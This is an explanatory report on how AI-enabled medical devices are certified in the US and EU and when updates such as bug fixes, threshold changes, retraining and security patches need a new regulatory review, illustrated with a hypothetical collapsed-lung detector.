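# Recertification and the updating of AI in medical devices

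## How AI medical devices are certified and why they need updates

AI-enabled medical devices are devices whose output depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and they often consist only of software. Most are used in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Typical products mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, or move a chest X-ray that seems to show a collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's reading list. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most of these products before they are sold. In the European Union, the manufacturer must show that the product meets the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent examiner usually has to confirm this.

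Certification applies to the product as it was when reviewed. If the manufacturer later changes the model, the new version may need its own review before it reaches patients. Recertification here means any such review, whichever body carries it out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices, however, expect their devices to change.

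### The three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The class largely determines what the manufacturer must include in its marketing submission, the application it files before selling the device or a significantly changed version of it.

Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II and take the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, the "predicate", and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance. The FDA cleared CXRDetectAI this way in July 2026 (FDA, 2026). The software flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung, and its predicate was an older product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage. CXRDetectAI flagged 97.4% of collapsed lung cases (its sensitivity), against 88.92% for the older device. It correctly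 left unflagged 96.8% of patients without a collapsed lung (its specificity), against 90.51%. The manufacturer tested its software on 839 X-rays, 190 of them showing a collapsed lung. The margin of error on the older device's sensitivity is too narrow for 190 cases, so the two devices must have been tested on different sets of images, which may explain part of the gap.

A manufacturer can make a De Novo request for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later manufacturers can use the first product as their predicate. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes one such order, effective June 17, 2026, for machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiological images. The software comes with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes that the FDA authorises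 in advance and the tests each change must pass.

High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence on the device itself.

Most AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route: IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, of which 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. The FDA cautions that its list is incomplete, but the proportion looks stable. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* put the 510(k) share at 1,376 of 1,430 at the end of 2025. In October 2025, an industry petition asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from parts of the 510(k) requirement. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused on April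 1, 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

### The European route

Before selling a medical device in the EU, a manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. No single agency clears devices, and the amount of outside scrutiny depends on the device's risk class under the Medical Device Regulation: I, IIa, IIb or III. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer makes the declaration alone. From Class IIa upwards, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the task by a national authority, which audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines technical documentation and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which allows it to be sold throughout the EU.

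Under Rule 11, which covers software, a product that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. A collapsed-lung detector could plausibly fall in IIb or III, although the same product is Class II in the United States. Diagnostic AI therefore rarely avoids review by a notified body. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes the notified body as having the place in the approval process that the FDA has in the US. The EU's AI Act is due to add further duties.

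### What exactly the regulator certifies

A certificate covers a specific version of the software, with a stated purpose and a measured performance. For example, the FDA (2025) cleared Annalise Enterprise, another chest X-ray triage tool, to help trained clinicians decide which X-rays of patients aged 22 or over to read first, but not to make or rule out a diagnosis. The published summary lists ten makes of X-ray equipment in the test data, which included 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks. It also warns that performance on some findings may differ under certain conditions, such as when patients are lying face down.

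The summary gives performance at several alert thresholds. The model assigns each X-ray a score, and the software raises an alert when the score reaches the threshold. For collapsed lung the figures were:

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.25 | 96.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.30 | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.35 | 93.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.40 | 90.7% | 96.7% |

Among 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the software would miss 29 at the lowest threshold and 93 at the highest. Among 1,000 without one, it would raise 118 false alerts at the lowest threshold and 33 at the highest. A model's performance can thus vary considerably with its threshold, so a statement about its accuracy means little unless the threshold is given.

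When a model changes, its earlier performance figures no longer apply, because the new model gives new scores to the same images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial breast-screening product, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Transpara grades each examination from 1 to 10. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, version 1.7 gave the top grade to 642 (87.1%) and version 2.1 gave it to 689 (93.5%).

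That is a clear improvement on average. But although 58 cancers rose into the top grade, 11 dropped out of it, and both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least intermediately suspicious. The change was less favourable for the 200 interval cancers, which were found after a screening round had missed them, as 23 gained the top grade and 24 lost it. The newer version also gave the top grade to more of the women whom radiologists had called back for what proved to be a false alarm, 963 against 774. A hospital that had set its procedures around version 1.7 would have had to reconsider them. All the images came from one model of mammography machine, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either version performs on others.

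The evidence for a device's stated performance is usually more limited than the evidence from a drug trial. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract study details from 1,227 public FDA summaries, and checked samples of its work against human readers. Only about 10% of the summaries described prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients as they arrive. That share has barely changed over the years, while the share describing tests at more than one site has risen from 20% to over half. Some manufacturers may have done more testing than their summaries describe, but a typical sensitivity figure comes from stored images taken on the machines that hospitals owned at the time.

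### Locked models, continuous learning and drift

The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. It stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it. In continuous learning, software changes the model while it is in use, without a person deciding on each change. The FDA's nearest term, continual machine learning, also covers updates that a manufacturer tests before release. A regulator certifying a locked model can test it and know that hospitals will run the same one, but a continuously learning model may differ from the tested version within weeks.

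A locked model can become less accurate if patients, equipment or clinical practice have changed since it was trained. This loss of accuracy is called drift. (The FDA uses "data drift" for the change in the incoming data, which may or may not reduce accuracy.) A new X-ray detector or a software upgrade on an existing machine can alter contrast and sharpness in ways that a radiologist adjusts to without much thought, but González and colleagues point out that deep learning models can fail on such slight variations.

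*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports drift in Google's mammography system. The researchers first tested the system on stored images from 115,973 women whom five National Health Service (NHS) screening services had seen in 2015 and 2016. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. In 2023 they ran the same version on new patients at two London services, without letting its output affect anyone's care. At the threshold set from the older data, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

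After about two weeks the team raised the threshold. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7% at both services. The system still ranked women by risk as well as before. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer suitable. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to differences between the 2016 and 2023 images. Recall by human readers also changed, so some of the change came from differences in the women attending.

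Differences in equipment may have contributed. In the stored images, the system had flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those whose mammograms came from the older Lorad Selenia. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of a different screening programme, supports this explanation. In that study, setting a separate threshold for each of three machines cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third.

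The team noticed the problem quickly because a recall rate is visible at once. A fall in sensitivity would have been much harder to spot. Screening found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the silent run, too few to show whether the system had begun to miss more cancers, and the figures varied widely from week to week.

### Kinds of update

Manufacturers use the word "update" for changes that carry very different risks. A bug fix corrects ordinary program code around the model, such as a routine that sends an alert to the wrong list, and leaves the model itself unchanged. But if the faulty code prepares images for the model, fixing it changes the model's input and therefore its scores.

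A security patch fixes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The Congressional Research Service notes that US law requires manufacturers of most internet-connected devices to have a plan for dealing with such flaws after sale. A good patch leaves every clinical output unchanged, which the manufacturer can check by running the same images through the old and new versions.

A threshold change moves the score at which the software raises an alert. It either increases both sensitivity and false alerts or reduces both. The model and its scores stay the same, so the manufacturer can work out the effect from stored scores if it has them for the right patients and machines.

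Retraining changes the model's internal values, which may raise or lower any of its performance scores. González and colleagues write that retraining on all the old images plus the new ones often fails in practice because privacy rules may block access to the old images or the training may require too much computing power. Training only on the new images risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model adapts to the recent data and loses what it had learned from the earlier data. One remedy is to keep a sample of the old images and mix them into the new training.

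In an update for new input equipment, the manufacturer declares the device fit for a scanner or X-ray unit on which it had not tested the device before. The code may not change, but the manufacturer needs evidence from that equipment. If the evidence shows that the device performs poorly, the device will need one of the other changes as well.

With a new claim, the manufacturer extends the device's use to another disease or a younger group of patients, or from sorting images to diagnosing. The 2025 clearance of Annalise Enterprise was for a new claim. Its predicate was the same company's earlier triage product, which detected a different set of findings with different models.

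A single release can combine several of these changes. The US and the EU use different legal tests to decide which ones need a new review. The FDA reminded the maker of CXRDetectAI that manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes even when the agency doesn't need to review them first.

### A collapsed-lung detector on new X-ray units

An imaginary device that detects collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays can illustrate the choices. In this condition, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. In this example, the FDA has cleared the device at 90% sensitivity, about the same as Annalise Enterprise at its highest published threshold. Like Annalise Enterprise, it only moves X-rays up the reading list.

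Hospitals then install a new model of X-ray unit, and the new units image 500 patients with a collapsed lung each month. At its certified sensitivity, the software would flag 450 of them and miss 50. On the new units its sensitivity is only 80%, so it flags 400 and misses 100, which leaves 50 more patients a month without an alert. A radiologist will still read their X-rays, but in the ordinary order, which can mean hours later. That delay can be fatal in a tension pneumothorax, where trapped air builds up and presses on the heart.

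Three repairs are possible, and each suits a different cause:

- Correct a software error in reading the new files. The new units may store brightness values in a format that the software misreads, so that the model receives a distorted picture.
- Lower the alert threshold. This makes sense if the model still ranks patients correctly on the new units but gives all of them lower scores, the mirror image of what happened in London.
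- Retrain the model on images from the new units. The manufacturer needs this if the model has trouble telling a collapsed lung from a healthy one in the new images, since no threshold will then restore both sensitivity and specificity.

For every month spent waiting for a review, the software fails to flag 50 patients it should have flagged, so a three-month review would mean 150 missed patients. That is a strong reason to release the fix immediately, especially when the manufacturer has found a clear coding error.

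The repair can also do harm. A lower threshold brings more false alerts, which push other urgent X-rays down the list and may lead radiologists to take the alerts less seriously. A corrected file reader could mishandle images from the older units. Retraining is the riskiest of the three, because the older units may image far more patients than the new ones. Suppose the older units image 5,000 true cases a month and the new ones 500. If the retrained model recovers the full ten points of sensitivity on the new units but loses one point on the old ones, it flags 50 more cases a month on the new units and 50 fewer on the old. If it loses two points on the old units, patients as a whole are worse off than if the manufacturer had left the defect alone, and the extra misses occur in hospitals where the old version had been working properly.

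## Which changes need a new review in the United States

Whether the maker of the X-ray software must wait for FDA review before releasing a repair depends on how much the change could affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The maker judges this itself, and the FDA may check that judgement later.

### The legal test

For devices that reached the market by 510(k) or De Novo, the test is in 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a section of the federal regulations. A manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before selling a device that it has "significantly changed or modified" in design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. Two kinds of change count as significant:

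- a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example in its design or materials
- a "major change or modification in the intended use of the device".

The manufacturer may not sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

The word "could" makes this test stricter than it first appears. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), explains that if a risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must file a 510(k) even if its later tests find nothing unexpected. The effect can also be an improvement, so a change intended to reduce a known risk significantly, or made in response to injuries, will probably need a 510(k). The guidance sets no numerical threshold for a significant effect, such as a certain change in sensitivity, and the FDA acknowledges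 that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently.

High-risk devices with a PMA have a stricter rule. Under section 814.39(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer must obtain approval of a PMA supplement before making "a change affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device". Because this wording omits "significantly", a smaller effect is enough to require a supplement. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a manufacturer can make a change that affects neither safety nor effectiveness without a supplement and mention it in its next periodic report. The PMA rule applies to very few AI-enabled devices.

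### The FDA's flowchart for software changes

The 2017 guidance turns the 510(k) test into a flowchart of four questions. It is not binding, and none of its worked examples mentions machine learning. For each change, the manufacturer works through the questions until an answer shows whether it probably needs a new 510(k). If it probably doesn't, the manufacturer should document its reasoning.

Question 1 is whether the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen security, with no other effect on the software or device. If so, the manufacturer can usually document the change instead of seeking a new review. If the change turns out to have another effect, the manufacturer moves on to the other questions.

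Question 2 is whether the change only returns the device to its specification, the written description of how the cleared version should behave. Two of the FDA's examples concern a laboratory analyser that wrongly merged new records with old ones. In one, the requirement was sound but the programmers had made a coding error, so the manufacturer could document the repair. In the other, the requirement itself was badly worded, so the manufacturer had to change the specification and go on to question 3. The answer does not depend on how dangerous the fault was. The FDA would also let a manufacturer document the repair of a barcode error that could have linked test results to the wrong patient, because the cleared specification already covered the correct behaviour.

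Question 3 is about risk and has two parts. Under part 3a, the manufacturer will probably need a 510(k) if the change creates or alters a hazard or a cause of one, the resulting harm could be serious, and the cleared device does not already control the risk effectively. Serious harm includes any injury that needs professional treatment. In the FDA's example, the maker of a brain-activity monitor adds a third measurement to the two that the FDA had cleared. An error in calculating it could mislead a doctor in a new way, so the manufacturer should file a 510(k).

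Part 3b covers risk controls, the features that limit a hazard. Changing a control needed to prevent serious harm probably requires a 510(k), while adding a redundant one probably does not. If a manufacturer split an infusion pump's single blockage alarm into two more informative ones, the FDA would expect a submission because patients depend on that alarm.

Question 4 is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functionality, or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use. A change that makes a laboratory analyser 5% faster by moving samples more quickly needs no submission. A change that makes it 20% faster by shortening the chemical reaction does need one, because the shorter reaction could alter the results. The example closest to diagnostic AI is an improved algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The manufacturer should file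 a submission because the new algorithm changes sensitivity and specificity.

The FDA also warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm, one that directly serves the intended use, may require a 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. The flowchart does not cover new claims, such as one for a second disease. The FDA addresses those in a companion guidance.

### Adding up small changes

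A manufacturer must compare each new version with the one in its most recent clearance, not just with the previous release. Suppose the FDA cleared the X-ray software at 90% sensitivity and the manufacturer then makes four small revisions, each of which lowers sensitivity by half a percentage point. Each revision looks negligible compared with the previous version, but the fourth version is two points worse than the cleared one and misses 100 more cases among 5,000. The manufacturer must file for a new review once the combined effect could be significant.

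When a release contains several changes, the manufacturer assesses them separately and together. If only one needs a 510(k), the manufacturer can release the others immediately, provided they work independently of the one under review.

A manufacturer that decides not to file a new 510(k) must record the change, its analysis and the reasons for its decision. It must also test the changed device and have someone review and approve the change. An FDA investigator can ask for these records. Otherwise the agency may first learn of the change from the next 510(k), which should describe earlier unreviewed changes in as much detail as the original submission. The guidance cites the FDA's old quality rules, and a summary of the *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, published by the FDA's device centre, lists new ones for 2026. Manufacturers must still document their changes, as the FDA reminded the maker of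 CXRDetectAI in July 2026.

### The X-ray repairs

Correcting the file reader is the repair most likely to avoid review. If the cleared specification covers every X-ray file that follows the standard medical image format, and the new units' files follow it, then software that misreads those files departs from its specification. The manufacturer can then document the repair under question 2. The FDA gives a similar example, in which an image archive sent requests that broke the same standard.

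If the specification covers only certain makes of X-ray unit, or leaves out the brightness format that causes the problem, the manufacturer has to extend it, and question 2 no longer decides whether a new review is needed. Under question 3a, a misread file could be a new cause of a missed collapsed lung. A short specification written years earlier could therefore lead to a review that a fuller one would have avoided.

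Read literally, the FDA's principle about intent would require a 510(k) for almost any serious bug fix, because the manufacturer makes the fix to reduce a known risk. The barcode example suggests that the FDA does not apply the principle to repairs that only restore the specification.

Retraining the model almost certainly needs a 510(k). It could cause new misses on the older units, which is a new cause of harm under question 3a, and it changes diagnostic performance under question 4, as in the heart-rhythm example. Good test results would not remove the duty to file, because the legal test concerns what the change could do. The manufacturer could release the retrained model without a new 510(k) if the FDA had already authorised the change in a PCCP.

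Lowering the alert threshold is the hardest repair to classify. If the cleared specification sets a particular threshold, any other value departs from it. If the specification instead requires 90% sensitivity, the manufacturer can argue that a lower threshold on the new units only restores the performance the FDA cleared. Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on the specification. Both concern a surgical robot that halts when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In one, the manufacturer lets the instrument tip move further before the robot halts. The manufacturer finds the wider limit safe but should still file, because the limit exceeds the cleared specification. In the other, the manufacturer adjusts the sensor thresholds to prevent needless halts and keeps the tip within the cleared limit. That change does not require a filing under question 3b, though the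 manufacturer must still consider question 4.

For the X-ray software, question 4 is the main obstacle, because moving a threshold always changes sensitivity or specificity. If one threshold applies to every hospital, the effect on the older units could be large. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 would increase false alerts by nearly 80%, based on Annalise Enterprise's published figures.

The manufacturer could apply the lower threshold only to images from the new units. Sensitivity on those units would return to about 90%, and nothing would change for patients on the older ones. This version would be the easiest to justify without a 510(k). The manufacturer would still have to show that specificity on the new units had not fallen far below the cleared figure. It would also be adding code to select the threshold for each machine, and that code could select the wrong one.

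The manufacturer might also argue that a radiologist still reads every X-ray, so the cleared device already controls the risk of a missed alert. That argument is weaker for false alerts, which can delay care for other urgent patients. Two careful manufacturers could reach different conclusions, and one that wrongly decided against filing would be selling an uncleared device. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss such unclear cases with the division that cleared the product.

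### Types of submission and fees

A manufacturer that has to file a 510(k) can use the Traditional form or, for some changes to its own device, the shorter Special form. The FDA created the Special 510(k) in 1998 to use the testing that manufacturers already do when they change a design, and it intends to review each one within 30 days (FDA, 2019). Under the FDA's *How To Prepare A Special 510(k)*, the change must either need no performance data or be testable with well-established methods, and the FDA must be able to review any results in summary form.

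A corrected file reader could well qualify for a Special 510(k). A new threshold might too, if the manufacturer can recalculate performance from stored scores using an accepted method. A retrained model fits less well because reviewers may want the full study. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finalizes Updates to the Special 510(k) Program*, a manufacturer cannot use the Special form when another FDA document recommends complete test reports.

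For PMA devices, the type of supplement depends on the change. A real-time supplement covers a minor change, which the manufacturer and the FDA review together in a meeting or similar forum. A 180-day supplement covers a significant change, such as one to software or specifications, and usually requires new laboratory or technical testing but no new clinical study. A panel-track supplement covers a new indication or a significant change in design or performance that needs substantial clinical data. A special supplement lets manufacturers make some safety improvements before approval. A 30-day notice covers changes to manufacturing methods but not to design.

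The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027. The time goals come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The goals are in "FDA days", which count only the days when the agency has a submission under review.

| Submission | Goal for a decision | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
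|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), Traditional or Special | 90 FDA days | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Real-time PMA supplement | 90 FDA days | $44,571 | $11,143 |
| 180-day PMA supplement | 180 FDA days | $95,510 | $23,878 |
| Panel-track PMA supplement | 180 FDA days, or 320 with an advisory committee | $509,386 | $127,347 |

The 510(k) fee rose by about 10% from the previous year's $26,067. Many companies pay much less because they qualify as small businesses. According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, 51% of 510(k) submitters did so in fiscal year 2025. A Special 510(k) has the same fee as other 510(k)s, though it requires less paperwork and may save time.

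### How long a review takes

The FDA's goal is to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days. The count stops while the manufacturer answers the agency's questions, so a review can meet the goal and still last much longer than 90 days. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives both measures for submissions received in fiscal year 2025, with decisions up to June 30, 2026:

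| 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2025 | All devices | Radiology office |
|---|---|---|
| Decided within 90 FDA days | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average FDA days | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Average days with the manufacturer | 65.7 | 71.9 |
| Average total days | 141.2 | 149.8 |
| Total days, 40th percentile | 102 | 122 |
| Total days, 60th percentile | 153 | 166 |

The radiology office met its goal almost every time, yet the average submission took five months in total. Manufacturers accounted for nearly half of that time. The FDA's tables do not give the median, but it must lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which were 122 and 166 days.

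Figures for fiscal year 2026, including a radiology average of 97 days, are misleadingly low because the office had decided only 152 of the 339 submissions it had accepted, and the quickest reviews finish first. MedTech Dive (2026) reported research by the investment bank BTIG that put the average for all 510(k) clearances in the first half of 2026 at about 156 days, up by seven or eight days.

The FDA and industry also share a goal for average total time, which was 124 days for submissions received in fiscal year 2024 and 112 days for 2025. They missed the 2024 goal. The FDA's report to Congress still listed the 2025 goal as pending. The averages in the table show only roughly whether it was met, because the official calculation uses a different method.

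The quarterly tables do not separate Special from Traditional 510(k)s, so they do not show how often the FDA meets its 30-day aim. They suggest, however, that very fast reviews are uncommon in radiology. Among submissions received in fiscal year 2025, the fastest fifth took up to 86 days in total in the FDA's radiology office, compared with up to 30 days in its orthopaedic office. The radiology office handles scanners and other equipment as well as AI, so the figures for AI alone could differ.

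The FDA reports that it met its fiscal year 2024 goals for PMA supplements, deciding 99% of both 180-day and real-time supplements on time. Few of these supplements concern radiology, and the FDA's radiology office received no real-time supplements in fiscal year 2025 or the first nine months of 2026.

The defect in the X-ray example leaves 50 more patients a month without an alert. That would mean about 50 missed alerts during a 30-day Special 510(k) review, or about 250 during an average radiology review of 150 days. Neither figure includes alerts missed while the manufacturer collects test images and prepares the submission. If the manufacturer first asks the FDA for written advice on its test plan, through a procedure called a Pre-Submission, the agency aims to reply within 70 days.

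## Safety fixes that may go out before review

A safety fix is a change made to remove or reduce a known hazard in a device already in use. A manufacturer can sometimes release one without waiting months for a review. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general exemption for safety fixes, but each has several narrower rules, and the manufacturer has to work out which of them, if any, covers its fix.

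### Safety fixes and improvements

Under the US regulation *Reports of corrections and removals* (eCFR), a manufacturer that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA in writing within 10 working days of starting. Corrections include repairing, modifying, adjusting or relabelling a device. Manufacturers do not have to report actions that improve a device's performance or quality without reducing a risk to health or remedying a violation of the law.

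A release that only makes the X-ray software run faster is therefore an enhancement, while one that stops it missing collapsed lungs on the new units is a safety fix. A new model that raises sensitivity everywhere from 90% to 93% is harder to classify. It will help patients, but the old model was performing as the FDA had cleared it. In its guidance on distinguishing recalls from enhancements, the FDA treats a violation of the law as the key factor. A device that meets its specification and has an accurate label would not normally violate the law, so the better model would usually be an enhancement.

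The manufacturer's report must describe the fault, the correction and any known injuries, give the number of devices affected, name all customers, and include copies of what the manufacturer told them. Filing it is not an admission that the device harmed anyone. The FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval* sets out separate rules for harmful events. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, but only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer that has reported a correction under those rules does not have to report it again.

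Reporting a repair does not authorise it. For a 510(k) device, the manufacturer has to answer two separate questions:

| Effect of the change | Reduces a risk to health | Does not reduce a risk to health |
|---|---|---|
| Only restores the cleared specification | Release it, and report it within 10 working days | Release it and keep a record |
| Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | File a new 510(k), and report the correction | File a new 510(k) |

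A serious defect thus adds a duty to report without removing the duty to seek review.

### Repairs that restore the cleared version

The most useful exemption for ordinary bugs is in question 2 of the FDA's 2017 flowchart, for changes that only return the device to its specification. The FDA still expects the manufacturer to assess how the repair affects risk and performance. The exemption can also cover a feature that the cleared specification included but the programmers had not yet built. A manufacturer can usually reword an unclear requirement, or write down a missing one, without a new 510(k), as long as the code and performance specifications stay the same.

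This exemption suits ordinary code better than it suits AI models. A specification can state exactly how software should read a file, so anyone can check whether it does. A model's specification usually gives a performance figure, such as 90% sensitivity, which allows for one missed case in ten. One missed collapsed lung, though an error, therefore does not show that the device has departed from its specification.

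### Security patches

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, requires manufacturers to patch "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Manufacturers must patch known unacceptable weaknesses on a regular, justified cycle, and critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

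The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) notes that failing to meet this duty is a prohibited act. Reviewers also consider whether a manufacturer can update a device securely and quickly, including when the device contains AI. Section 524B took effect for new submissions on March 29, 2023, so an older device comes under it when its manufacturer next files a submission for it.

This duty is practical because the flowchart exempts patches that affect only security. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the agency also does not intend to enforce the reporting duty for a dangerous weakness if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm from it, and if the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, fixes the weakness within 60, and belongs to a group that shares information about security threats.

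For AI-enabled devices, the main difficulty is that the patch must have no other effect. Suppose the X-ray software decodes images with a standard software library, and someone finds a flaw in the library that would let an attacker take over the computer. The corrected library might round brightness values slightly differently, which would change the model's scores. If the scores on stored test images stay the same, the manufacturer can release the patch. If they differ, the manufacturer has to go on to the FDA's questions about risk and clinical performance, even though it must still patch quickly.

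Some security weaknesses lie in the model itself. An attacker might alter an X-ray in ways that a radiologist would not notice but that cause the model to miss a collapsed lung. One remedy is to retrain the model on altered images, but this could also change its results on ordinary ones, so the manufacturer could not say that the security fix affects nothing else.

### Repairs during a recall

During a recall, a manufacturer may also be able to release a significant repair to a 510(k) device before the FDA clears the repair. A recall can involve correcting devices where they are, without sending them back. The FDA's memorandum *510(k) Requirements During Firm-Initiated Recalls* (1995), usually known as K95-1, describes the procedure, and the FDA's 2017 software guidance refers manufacturers to it for recalls.

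Before 1995, FDA compliance staff would assess a proposed repair and could allow the manufacturer to correct devices already sold. If the repair also needed a 510(k), the manufacturer generally had to obtain clearance before making the same correction to new stock. Two parts of the agency could therefore review one repair and disagree about it, which delayed the correction. K95-1 combined the two reviews in these steps:

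1. The manufacturer tells the FDA about the repair before carrying it out.
2. Compliance staff decide whether the repair only restores the original specification. If it does, no 510(k) is needed.
3. If the repair alters the device, the device reviewers decide whether it needs a 510(k). The FDA expects that it usually will, because recalls tend to involve risks to health.
4. If a 510(k) is needed, the reviewers try to judge during the recall whether the repair solves the problem and whether the altered device would be substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one.
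5. If they are satisfied, the manufacturer files a short 510(k) for a correction already under way. The FDA can then let it apply the repair to both existing and new products before clearance.

The FDA aims to review the short filing within 30 days, mainly to check that it is complete and contains only the agreed changes. The memorandum sets no deadline for the earlier assessment. The FDA calls the short filing a special 510(k), but it is different from the Special 510(k) used for ordinary changes, which does not allow a manufacturer to release a change early.

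K95-1 is the closest thing 510(k) devices have to an emergency exemption, but it only states how the FDA intends to use its discretion. It doesn't bind the agency or give manufacturers a right to release anything. But if a manufacturer can't supply enough information during the recall, for example because the repair needs extensive testing, it must file a traditional 510(k) and wait for clearance. It can ask for a faster review, which the FDA will grant if it agrees that the device is urgently needed.

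A manufacturer that releases its repair and reports it nine working days later has met the reporting deadline, but it cannot use K95-1, which excludes repairs that the FDA learns about only after their release.

### High-risk devices

For devices with premarket approval, the regulations do allow some safety changes before the FDA approves them. The manufacturer files a special supplement marked "Changes Being Effected" under 21 CFR 814.39(d). It can make the change once the FDA acknowledges that the change qualifies. The permitted changes are narrow:

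- adding or strengthening a warning, precaution, contraindication or instruction for safe use
- removing a misleading, false or unsupported claim about what the device can be used for
- adding a specification or test to manufacturing or quality control.

The Federal Register (2008) sets out the FDA's plan to allow early labelling changes only if they reflect newly acquired information and there is sufficient evidence that the device causes the harm being warned about.

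A repair to an AI model is not on this list. The FDA states that the procedure does not apply to changes in a device's design, specifications or software. The agency also requires a supplement when device failures or unexpected harm require a modification. A manufacturer can therefore warn doctors that its high-risk software misses certain cancers before the FDA approves the new wording, but it needs approval before releasing a version that finds them.

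There is no equivalent regulation for 510(k) devices. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device has to rely on the FDA's discretion under K95-1, but that discretion can extend to software. When it does, a moderate-risk device can receive a repair sooner than a high-risk one.

### Urgent corrections in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a field safety corrective action is a step a manufacturer takes, for technical or medical reasons, to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. A serious incident is one that has led or might lead to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report the action to the national authority before taking it, except in urgent cases, when the manufacturer can act first and report afterwards.

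The manufacturer must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health and within two days for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must send users a field safety notice that explains the fault without understating the risk and tells them what to do. It normally shows the authority a draft first, but it can skip this step too in urgent cases.

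These exceptions concern the national authority and do not remove the notified body's role in approving changes. For Class III devices, Annex IX of the Regulation requires the notified body to approve any change that could affect the device's safety and performance, with no exception for urgent repairs. For most Class IIa and IIb software, the certificate covers the manufacturer's quality system, and the notified body examines the technical files of a sample of products. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers, and must submit the product changes specified in their contract.

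An urgent repair can go out before review if it leaves the certified design unchanged. If the repair changes the design, two duties may conflict. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to act immediately when its device does not meet the Regulation, by correcting, withdrawing or recalling it, but another part of the same law may require approval for the correction. The cautious way to meet both duties is to warn hospitals or restrict the device immediately, and to release the changed model only after the notified body agrees.

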